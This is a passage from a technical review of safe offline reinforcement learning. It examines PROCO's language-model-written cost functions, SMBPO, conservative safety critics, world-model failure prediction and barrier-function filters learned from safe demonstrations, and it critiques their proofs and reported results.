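The unsafe examples mattered more in a task where a two-legged walker must stay below a speed of 2.3415. A threshold 5% below the limit caught 98 of the 100 unsafe transitions and one 10% below caught 99, so the language model moved it to 15% below. The log records the walker's speed only at the end of each step, but the walker can break the limit partway through, which can't be learned from the written rule.

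Both checks have limits. A function that misses 1% of all violations has a 37% chance of catching all 100 in a random sample. The 10% minimum applies to any log, so if a very careful driver recorded the log, the language model would have to widen the margin until a tenth of the driving counted as unsafe. Neither check can reveal a danger that is missing from both the description and the 100 examples. Xue and colleagues note that the method also fails if the robot's observations lack something that the cost depends on.

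### Imagined steps into danger

To generate unsafe data, the program picks a recorded state, adds random noise to the action the current policy would choose, and predicts the next state with all five networks. If any of the five predictions lands in the flagged region, the transition gets a cost of 1. The program keeps only these transitions. One round covers 500,000 starting states. The program also relabels the recorded states with the same cost function, and 10% to 30% of them now count as unsafe.

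PROCO allows rollouts of any length, but the main experiments used a single step. The printed formula for the filter doesn't fit one-step rollouts, because it adds up the costs of the states in which the robot acts, and the only such state is the recorded one. The appendix instead uses the cost of the predicted next state, and the code presumably does the same.

The critic is a feasibility function, V. Each state has a score h, which is positive if the state is unsafe and negative otherwise, and V estimates the worst score that the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can. A positive V marks a state as infeasible. The training target is

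(1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max(h(s), V(s′))

For a generated transition, the program uses whichever of the five predicted next states has the highest V. This pessimism matters because a program that optimises inside a learned model tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically (*Towards Safe World Models*, 2026).

Suppose h is 1 for unsafe states and −1 for the rest. A state t steps from an unavoidable violation then has a value of −1 + 2γ^t, which is positive only when γ^t is above one half. With γ = 0.99, the critic can recognise an infeasible state up to 68 steps before the violation, but with γ = 0.9 only up to 6 steps before.

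V should reflect the safest action in each state, so training biases it heavily towards low values. With the setting used for the navigation tasks, it takes about nine dangerous actions to outweigh one safe one. Discarding the harmless rollouts therefore makes the critic more cautious, because the data accumulates dangerous actions but not imagined safe ones.

The policy and the reward critic train only on the logged data. When Xue and colleagues also trained them on the generated data, the average reward fell from 0.14 to 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the reward of the worst recorded trajectory and 1 is that of the best.

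### Why a cautious cost function limits model error

Xue and colleagues first prove that the critic gives every infeasible state a positive value if γ is large enough and two assumptions hold. A violation must follow any infeasible state within a fixed number of steps, and the ensemble's predictions must always include the true next state. Five predictions will almost never include the exact next state of a robot with continuous positions and speeds. Xue and colleagues accept that this rarely holds and replace it with a limit, δ, on the model's error in one step. Theorem 4.7 then gives a lower bound on the critic's value for an infeasible state:

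(1 − γ^t) · h_min + γ^t · E[h] − γ^t · t · K · δ

Here t is the number of steps until the robot reaches an unsafe state, E[h] is the expected score at that point, and h_min is the score of a safe state. K measures how much the expected score can change when the distribution of states changes. Only the last term depends on the model's error. It contains t because each prediction starts from the slightly wrong result of the previous one.

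The wheeled robot from the first section shows why the cautious cost function helps. It is 49 centimetres from the wall, moving at 2 metres per second, and needs 50 centimetres to stop. With steps of 0.05 seconds, it touches the wall in the ninth step even if it brakes as hard as it can. If the cost function flags everything within 30 centimetres of the wall, the robot reaches a flagged state in the third step. With scores of 1 and −1, γ = 0.99 and a model error of 5% per step, the bound is 0.65 for three steps and 0.005 for nine. For ten steps it is negative, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the critic detects the danger.

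The proof defines δ as a KL divergence but then wrongly uses t · δ as a limit on how far the predicted and real distributions can drift apart. That limit is valid if δ is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A KL divergence of δ allows a total variation of up to √(δ/2) per step. The 5% error in the example corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.005, so a model that looks very accurate by the paper's measure may still be too inaccurate for the guarantee. Replacing δ with √(δ/2) fixes the proof.

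The 30-centimetre margin also restricts the robot, which has to start braking 80 centimetres from the wall instead of 50 and can never come within 30 centimetres of it, however slowly it moves.

The margin also has an effect that the theorem doesn't describe. Because at least a tenth of the log counts as unsafe, part of the flagged region lies inside the data. The dynamics model then mostly predicts steps into states like those it has already seen, and many of the "unsafe" states it generates are near misses. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors got a similar effect by marking the reward as negative near the edge of the arena.

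### What an improvement of over 400% means

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 12 navigation tasks and 5 speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. They removed the unsafe data from the DSRL logs, except for 100 unsafe transitions per task that they kept for checking the cost function. They then added PROCO to three earlier algorithms for learning from logs (LSPC, CAPS and FISOR). The table gives averages over all 17 tasks. Costs are divided by 10, the highest cost per episode that they count as safe, although their stated goal is no violations.

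| Algorithm | Cost, alone | Cost, with PROCO | Reward, alone | Reward, with PROCO | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 2 | 8 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 1 | 12 |
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0 | 15 |

Xue and colleagues report that PROCO improves safety by more than 400%, with separate figures of 555%, 427% and 1,011%. These figures are the differences between the two cost columns multiplied by 100, not percentage reductions, which cannot exceed 100%. For LSPC, the difference is 6.99 − 1.44 = 5.55, reported as 555%. The 427% for CAPS means that the average cost fell by about 43 per episode. As percentage reductions, the three results are 79%, 86% and 94%, which are still large.

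The drop in violations came with a large loss of reward. With PROCO, FISOR's reward score was below 0.1 on nine of the 17 tasks, and on one of the car tasks it was slightly lower than that of the worst trajectory in the log. A robot that hardly does anything rarely breaks a constraint, so inactivity may explain some of the drop in violations.

The results also show how badly an algorithm can do when its training data contains no failures. A policy that imitated the safe log had a cost of 4.44 times the limit and was safe on none of the tasks. When Xue and colleagues put back a tenth of the unsafe data, FISOR's cost was still about 6.9 times the limit without PROCO, but about 0.75 times the limit with it. With all of the unsafe data restored, FISOR earned more reward without PROCO but was safer with it.

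Xue and colleagues also prove that the critic with PROCO rates each recorded state either as infeasible or as at least as dangerous as it would without PROCO. They conclude that adding PROCO cannot make a policy less safe by underestimating danger. This result is almost automatic for a log without violations, since a critic that has seen only safe scores gives every state the lowest possible value. The theorem also covers only the critic's estimates, not the policy's behaviour. On the walker's speed-limit task, adding PROCO raised the cost of LSPC from 0 to 2.08 and that of CAPS from 0.39 to 2.83. On the hopping robot's task, it raised the cost of LSPC from 2.19 to 5.86, although the runs varied a lot.

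### How much the generated states add

Xue and colleagues also ran PROCO with rollouts of different lengths, and without the dynamics model, using only the cautious cost function to relabel the log. All of these runs used FISOR. The table shows average results for each of the two kinds of task.

| Version | Cost, navigation | Cost, speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR alone | 11.82 | 8.01 |
| Relabelled log, no generated states | 1.66 | 0.33 |
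| PROCO, 1-step rollouts | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| PROCO, 2-step rollouts | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| PROCO, 5-step rollouts | 6.18 | 0.18 |

Relabelling some recorded states as failures accounts for about 93% of the fall in cost over all 17 tasks. Adding the generated states then roughly halves the remaining cost. So PROCO addresses the shortage of failures mainly by relabelling the log, and the learned model plays a smaller part.

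The table also contains the clearest evidence that model error can do harm. In the navigation tasks, cost was almost four times as high with five-step rollouts as with no model. In the speed-limit tasks, longer rollouts did no harm. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to the navigation tasks' dynamics, which are harder to learn.

A worse cost function also weakened the results, though less. The cost, averaged over all the tasks, rose from 0.60 to 1.51 when the prompt didn't ask for caution, and to 1.45 when the program skipped both checks. With no failures in the data, PROCO couldn't check the function on the 100 unsafe transitions but could still check it on the safe log, so the cost would probably lie between 0.60 and 1.45. The cost was almost the same with OpenAI's o4-mini, the default, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but rose to 0.97 with DeepSeek R1. None of the experiments used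 a description that left out a danger.

### A forerunner that learned from real falls

Both assumptions behind PROCO's first theorem come from an earlier paper by Thomas, Luo and Ma, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. Their algorithm, SMBPO, also generates unsafe states with an ensemble of dynamics models, but it learns online. It starts with data from random actions and retrains the models every 250 steps on everything the agent has experienced, including every real fall. The engineer supplies a rule that identifies unsafe states.

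SMBPO has no separate safety critic. An unsafe state brings a penalty C at every step from then on, and the ordinary reward critic learns to avoid it. The penalty has to be large enough that no reward collected on the way to a violation can make up for it:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, and H is the longest time between entering an infeasible state and the violation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 for H = 10 and 1.73 for H = 100. The penalty must be larger when violations can take longer to occur, because discounting reduces the weight of later penalties.

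SMBPO's rollouts are 10 steps long, and its models generate 90% of each training batch. Thomas, Luo and Ma found 10 steps slightly better than 5, whereas PROCO did much worse with 5 steps than with 1 in navigation. The tasks differ, since SMBPO's all involved walking or running robots. SMBPO also had an advantage over PROCO, because if its models predicted a fall wrongly, the agent's next real fall corrected them.

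When the models in the ensemble disagree, SMBPO's proof uses the worst prediction, as PROCO does, but its algorithm averages over the models because the worst case was too cautious and hindered exploration. PROCO can keep the worst case because it doesn't explore, although its low rewards suggest that the caution still hurts performance.

On four simulated robots, SMBPO matched or exceeded the reward of Recovery RL, SQRL and two other methods, with a fraction of their violations. The paper reports these results only as curves, without totals.

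### Predictions where the log is empty

Thomas, Luo and Ma point out a weakness in their guarantee that also applies to PROCO. Far from the recorded states, an ensemble would have to predict a very wide range of outcomes to be sure of including the true one, and no action might then qualify as safe under the guarantee. Real ensembles instead predict too narrow a range. Five networks trained on the same log can make the same mistake, and PROCO's pessimism has no effect unless at least one of them predicts an unsafe state.

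Safety-Gymnasium is an easy test of this assumption. Its hazards are marked patches of ground that the robot can drive across, and the physics don't change when a walker exceeds its speed limit. A model trained on a robot's motion next to a hazard can predict the robot's motion inside one. It would predict a collision, a fall or a dropped cup less accurately, because the motion changes abruptly at the moment of failure.

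The logs were also favourable because they probably contain many moments just before a crash. DSRL's agents often broke the constraint, and Xue and colleagues say that the data left after removing the violations vary in how feasible the states are. A cautious operator's log would have fewer such moments, so the model would have to predict further from its data.

In a small image-based experiment in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, a simulated car had to avoid two areas, but the training data for its dynamics model contained no examples of the car entering one of them. When the model had to predict a drive into that area, it wrongly predicted that the car would jump out to a safe place. PROCO's filter would discard such a rollout as harmless.

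To address this, the researchers count a prediction as a failure when the ensemble disagrees about it too much. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, with a model trained on 3,000 safe and unsafe attempts. The arm failed in 41% of attempts without a safety filter and in 30% with a filter that ignored disagreement. Counting disagreement as failure reduced the failure rate to 20% but raised the share of attempts that ran out of time from 1% to 8%. The limit on disagreement has to be set carefully. In the car experiment, loosening it by 0.3 lowered the filter's balanced accuracy from 0.94 to 0.71.

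### Failures in image-based world models

PROCO works only when the robot's state is a list of meaningful numbers, such as distances and speeds. Xue and colleagues say that current models can't write an accurate cost function for images, and that asking a vision-language model to judge every sample would be too expensive. Robots with cameras instead use a world model, a dynamics model that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how that state will change. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* trains a critic entirely on the world model's predictions.

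*AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify the constraint as an image instead of a sentence. During training, it picks images from the data at random and treats each one as the thing to avoid, so the filter gets as many examples of failure as it needs. Like PROCO's relabelling, this adds unsafe labels but no new information about the physics, so the world model may still be wrong about what a real accident looks like.

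*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that compression can also give a safe state and an unsafe one the same latent state. The filter must then treat both the same way, so if it rarely lets a failure through, it also blocks the safe state. For a critic, this blurs the constraint boundary, and more data cannot fix that if the encoder stays the same.

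There is also direct evidence that current world models predict failures badly. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) took robot actions that had failed when carried out and had a released world model predict how each would turn out. In one set of 484 failures from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, the model rated 79% as likely successes. It told successes from failures no better than guessing (it scored 0.497, where 0.5 is chance). *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) found that when a robot's grip fails, pretrained world models barely beat a predictor that assumes nothing moves.

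Xu and colleagues explain why a model may not learn about failure from a log. If each situation in the log appears with only one action, a model that ignores the action can fit the log exactly as well as one that captures the action's effect, yet it will predict the same outcome whatever the robot does next. Networks can still learn something from similar situations with different actions, so this problem is possible but not certain. PROCO depends on that learning because its rollouts use the model to predict the outcomes of actions that differ from the recorded ones.

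In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), a video model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations still generated realistic failures, such as a gripper that stopped short of its target or drifted away after contact. However, the evidence is a set of example rollouts, and a model can generate some believable failures while predicting success for most of the actions that really fail. To train a safety critic, the model must predict failure for the right actions.

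A safety filter can check an unreliable model while the robot works. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one the camera then shows, and becomes more cautious as the gap grows. Because it reacts only after the model has made an error, it helps more when the model drifts gradually than when an accident is sudden.

Xu and colleagues tried to correct the model itself. They took successful demonstrations and altered the actions partway through, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early. They ran each altered sequence in simulation or on a real arm to see whether it failed, then trained the released model further on the results. The share of the 484 failures that the model rated as likely successes fell to between 30% and 43% in four training runs. In the first of these runs, the model also wrongly predicted failure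 for 38% of successful actions, compared with 31% for a model trained further on the official data alone. On one of the three other sets of LIBERO tasks, it remained no better than guessing.

On the real arm, which moved a cup, the model predicted success for 10 of 30 failures, down from 27 of 30. Training used 90 failed attempts on the arm, so the repaired model needed real failures, as SMBPO's model did.

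The kind of failure mattered as well as the number. Xu and colleagues compared 140 altered demonstrations with 140 failures that a trained policy had made by itself, using the same amount of training for each. The model rated successful actions higher than failed ones by 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and by 0.014 with the policy's own failures. Each altered demonstration starts exactly like a successful one and then departs from it, which shows the model that a different action in the same situation leads to a different result. Xu and colleagues caution that the two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures, so the shared beginnings may not explain the whole gap.

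## Learning from safe data alone

PROCO adds a written rule to a log without failures. Other methods, which don't use such a rule, treat anything absent from the log as dangerous and train a critic or filter that keeps the agent close to familiar states. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable if the data contain no failures.

### Two buildings with the same log

Suppose a delivery robot has worked in one wing of a building for a year without an accident and has never entered the far corridor. The corridor could be harmless, or it could be part of a sterile area that the robot would contaminate, so that every state there has c = 1. In both cases, the corridor looks the same, the robot would move through it in the same way, and the year's log is identical.

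A training program computes its filter from the log, which is the same for both buildings, so it can't treat them differently. Let q be the probability that the resulting filter allows the robot into the corridor. The filter is wrong with probability 1 − q in the harmless building and q in the other. These probabilities add up to 1, so no program can have an error probability below 1/2 in both buildings, even with a second year of the same kind of data.

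The engineer therefore has to choose q on other grounds. A filter that keeps the robot out of the corridor may block harmless actions, while one that lets it in causes violations if the corridor is sterile. In the four-state chain from the first section, the equivalent choice is which value the critic assigns to the deleted state A. Assigning A a value of 1 gives every other state its correct value if A is a violation, but blocks a harmless path if it isn't.

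The engineer also has to choose how far around each recorded state to count as familiar. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) counts the expert's states as safe and the learner's as unsafe, which it describes as a simplifying assumption. It also counts a small ball of states around each expert state as safe, which assumes the expert always stayed at least that far from danger. If the ball's radius is 10 centimetres and the expert once passed 4 centimetres from the top of a staircase, the ball extends 6 centimetres past the edge. If the expert always stayed a metre away, the filter forbids 90 centimetres of safe floor.

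### A critic that distrusts unusual actions

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build distrust of the unfamiliar into the safety critic's loss. They add a term to the usual squared error between the critic's output and its target:

α · (average Q_risk of recorded actions − average Q_risk of the policy's actions)

Training makes the loss small, so this term pushes the critic's estimates down for actions in the replay buffer and up for actions that the current policy would choose. For a single state with a few possible actions, setting the derivative of the whole loss to zero gives

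Q_risk(s, a) = target + α · (π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1)

Here π is the policy's probability of the action and β is the action's share of the buffer in that state. Suppose a car brakes 90% of the time and accelerates 10% of the time in the buffer, and the policy now does each half the time. With α = 0.05, the estimated risk of accelerating rises by 0.2 and that of braking falls by about 0.02. The estimated risk averaged over the policy's actions is too high, but the estimate for an action common in the buffer can be slightly too low.

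If the buffer contains no failures, the target starts at about zero and the entire estimate comes from the extra term. The critic then measures how unusual an action is, which may be unrelated to how dangerous it is.

The agent draws up to 100 candidate actions from its policy and compares their estimated risk with a threshold, ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate), where χ is the failure rate the engineer will accept. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 1%, ε is 0.0002, far below the cutoff of 0.1 that Yang and colleagues use. In the practical version, the program takes the candidate with the lowest estimated risk whether or not any candidate passes, so the threshold seems not to affect the choice.

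### A bound for every update

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability after each policy update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · M / (1 − γ)²

The sampling error ζ comes from estimating the old policy's failure rate with a limited number of episodes. Δ is the critic's average overestimate of risk, so a larger Δ lowers the bound. The last term accounts for the change of policy. It grows with δ, the limit on the KL divergence between successive policies, and with M, the largest average difference in risk between the new policy's actions and the old policy's in any state.

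The experiments use γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, which makes the last term about 1,400 times M. To cancel it, Δ would have to be at least 14 times M, or more than 28 with the paper's worst-case value of M = 2. The program caps the critic's output at 1, so Δ cannot be that large. The theorem correctly shows that smaller updates and a more pessimistic critic help, but it does not guarantee the 3% failure rate at these settings.

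By a further theorem, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps if χ shrinks over time, so four times as much training doubles the bound. The proof relies on the same large Δ.

### Fewer failures, but not zero

The tests cover five simulated tasks:

- A point robot has to cross a maze with traps, and dies after spending 25 steps in them.
- A car with more complex dynamics has to do the same.
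- A robot arm has to push an upright block across a table without toppling it.
- The arm has to push a block without letting it leave a marked area.
- A four-legged robot, the Laikago, has to walk without falling. It starts from a policy that can already stand.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward. They show total failures only as curves, averaged over four runs. One baseline also has a safety critic, but it uses an ensemble of 20 networks instead of the extra loss term to express uncertainty. Its failure rate also fell to nearly zero, but later in training. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the new term. Changing α from 0.05 to 5 made almost no difference, which is surprising if the size of the penalty matters as much as the theory suggests.

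The extra term makes the agent more careful while it has few failures to learn from, but the critic still needs some, because its only information about danger is a signal of 1 when the agent fails. The paper states that zero failures is impossible when learning starts from scratch. Even with χ = 0, the agent had "quite a few failures" because the critic was inaccurate early on. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. In the car task, starting the buffer with 1,000 transitions that someone had marked as inside or outside a trap reduced failures further.

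*Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) uses a similar loss term to train a safety filter, but on states labelled unsafe as well as safe. The term stops the filter from overestimating the safety of states that the data don't cover.

### A safe set that shrank to the starting point

An agent can also learn which states are safe from demonstrations of success. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* trains a classifier to output 1 for states on trajectories that reached the goal. For any other state, the target is 0.3 times the classifier's output for the next state. The agent plans five steps ahead with a learned dynamics model and accepts only plans that end in a state rated at least 0.2. If the classifier is exact, a plan can end one step away from a successful trajectory (rated 0.3) but not two steps away (0.09), so the agent can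 explore only close to its past successes.

The demonstrations include both successes and deliberate violations. The violations train a separate constraint estimator. The safe set depends on the successes, so having too few successes makes the set too small.

The experiments used three simulated navigation tasks in which the agent saw only small images. When the agent had to steer around a block by choosing its velocity, it earned no reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations. In a task with a narrow passage between two chambers, the minimum was 50. When the agent controlled its acceleration instead of its velocity, it did not learn reliably with any number of demonstrations the researchers tried.

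The researchers traced the problem to a feedback loop. An agent with too few demonstrations often missed the goal, and its failed attempts went into the training data. The safe set then shrank, which made the goal harder to reach. After 50 updates in the block task, the set was almost empty and the agent stayed where it started.

The proposed remedy, optimistic forgetting, deletes the last 25 episodes from the buffer if their normalised reward is below 0.5. With this rule, the agent learned the block task from 25 demonstrations, a fifth of the earlier minimum, and the acceleration task from 125. But the deleted episodes may contain violations, which the constraint estimator needs. The results for these runs include rewards but no count of violations, so it is unclear whether the agent became less safe.

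One experiment compared demonstration datasets on a version of the block task where the agent saw its position directly. Each dataset had 200 demonstrations, half reaching the goal and half hitting the block. One came from hand-written controllers, and a more varied one came from a policy trained to produce several distinct behaviours. The agent with the controller data learned faster at first, but after 50 online episodes the agent with the more varied data had a larger safe set and a better map of its surroundings.

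The varied data also contained failures. The policy that produced the data trained for 4 million steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for hitting the block because the policy kept getting stuck there.

### A filter built only from safe demonstrations

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) trains a filter without unsafe demonstrations. It uses a control barrier function, a tool from control theory that assigns each state a number B, which is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter changes each proposed action as little as possible while limiting how fast B can fall. The limit tightens as B approaches zero, so the agent slows down as it nears the edge of the safe set. For example, if B may fall by at most twice its own value per second, it can fall by 1 per second at B = 0.5, by 0.2 per second at B = 0.1, and not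 at all at B = 0.

Training such a function normally requires examples of unsafe states. Castañeda and colleagues make substitutes in three steps:

1. A network learns to imitate the demonstrator, which gives the probability of each action in each state.
2. For each recorded state, the program draws random actions and keeps those that the demonstrator would have been very unlikely to take.
3. A learned dynamics model predicts the result of each such action one step later, and the program labels that predicted state unsafe.

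PROCO also takes single imagined steps away from the data, but it uses a written rule to identify the dangerous ones. Here, every unlikely step counts as dangerous, so the demonstrator's usual behavior determines what is safe.

They tested the filter in two simulations, using only camera images. In the first, a round robot had to cross a room with an obstacle in the middle. In the second, a car drove through a corridor with four right-angled turns. The filter had to correct crude controllers: the robot headed straight for its goal, and the car simply drove forward. Intervention is the sum of squared changes that the filter made to the actions. The table also shows two simpler filters, each at the setting, out of three, that had the lowest collision rate.

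| Filter | Room, time in violation | Room, intervention | Corridor, time in collision | Corridor, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.72% | 0 | 81.00% | 0 |
| Castañeda and colleagues | 0.28% | 109 | 1.56% | 278 |
| Allow only likely actions | 2.48% | 189 | 8.78% | 751 |
| Allow only actions on which an ensemble agrees | 42.88% | 53 | 78.60% | 43 |

The new filter was safer than the one that allowed only likely actions, and it interfered less. It evaluates where an action leads, so it can allow an unusual action that keeps the system in familiar states. If none of 200 candidate actions qualified, the two simpler filters let the original action through, which may explain some of their collisions.

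Collecting the safe data may have involved unsafe behavior. For the room, the program applied random actions and kept only the trajectories that had no collisions and stayed in the room. A physical robot collecting data this way would have suffered any collisions in the discarded trajectories. For the corridor, a person drove the car and recorded 450 five-second trajectories. Castañeda and colleagues also say that the filter is not guaranteed to keep the agent near its data, because training enforces the conditions only at sampled points.

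### Asking what the expert avoided

A demonstrator may leave a place unvisited because it is dangerous or because there was no reason to go there. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, try to distinguish these two cases. They also start from safe demonstrations, but need exact equations for the system's motion and a reference controller that pursues the task without regard for safety. They infer that a region is unsafe if the reference controller would go through it and the expert never does.

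The program simulates the reference controller with the current safety filter, then trains a constraint function towards 1 on the simulated states and −1 on the expert's states. It repeats these two steps until the constraint function converges. It then simulates the reference controller without a filter, labels the resulting states with the constraint function, and trains a barrier function on the labelled states.

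When the expert and the simulation both visit a state, the function's best output is the difference between their visit counts divided by the sum. Yang and Sibai use a cutoff of 0.6 for two of their tasks, so a state counts as unsafe if the simulation visits it at least four times as often as the expert.

This approach can find the constraint boundary as well as the unsafe states. For example, a careful driver avoids being 30 centimetres from a wall at 2 metres per second, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. Yang and Sibai cite a proof that an ideal version of the method recovers exactly the unsafe and infeasible states. That requires demonstrations that cover all the other states, and real experts don't visit them all. In their simplest task, the expert's paths all ran close to an obstacle, and the learned constraint also marked the empty space far away as unsafe.

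The table compares their filter with an earlier method that treats states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, and with a filter trained on true labels. Each cell gives the collision rate, then the success rate.

| Task | Edge of the data is unsafe | Yang and Sibai | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, obstacle | 0% / 9.8% | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0% / 95.0% | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% |
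| Car at fixed speed | 69.3% / 6.4% | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Quadrotor, avoid the ground | 75.0% / 0% | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% |

Without examples of failure, the older method was either too cautious or unsafe. With the point robot it never collided but rarely reached the goal, and with the car and the quadrotor it collided most of the time. Yang and Sibai's filter nearly matched the filter with true labels in three tasks. On the quadrotor it collided eleven times as often as that filter, although a slower version of the training cut its collision rate from 17.1% to 9.3%.

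They also tested Castañeda and colleagues' method, which collided in 65.7% of quadrotor runs. In simple tasks with dense demonstrations, the unsafe states it generated were often among those the expert had visited, so the same region was labeled both safe and unsafe.

The test setup favours Yang and Sibai's assumption. In the point-robot task, they created the expert by adding a correct safety filter to the same reference controller, so the expert left the controller's path only for safety. A human expert might also leave that path from habit or for comfort, and the method would then forbid safe states.

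Their simulated runs also contain failures, because the reference controller drives into obstacles. When they trained the barrier function on filtered runs instead, the point robot's collision rate rose from 0% to 2.2%. They expected filtered runs from the end of training to contain few unsafe states, the same imbalance that affects an ordinary safety critic.

### Dangerous states that look familiar

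All of these filters treat the states in their data as safe. Castañeda and colleagues assume that no demonstration contains a state from which the system is bound to fail, even if it has not failed yet. The log of the supervised robot in the first section violates this assumption, so a filter trained on it would let the robot return to states just before a collision when no supervisor is there.

An engineer needs some knowledge of real failures to find such mistakes, or to measure how many safe actions a filter refuses. The measurement in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* requires transitions labelled safe and unsafe. Yang and Sibai's results depend heavily on their cutoff, which they suggest choosing by trying several values on validation data. Comparing collision rates also requires knowing what counts as a collision.

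*Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* argues that successful demonstrations include too few unsafe states to protect a robot that strays from the demonstrated behavior. Treating recorded collisions as failures made the paper's robots safer without lowering their success rate.
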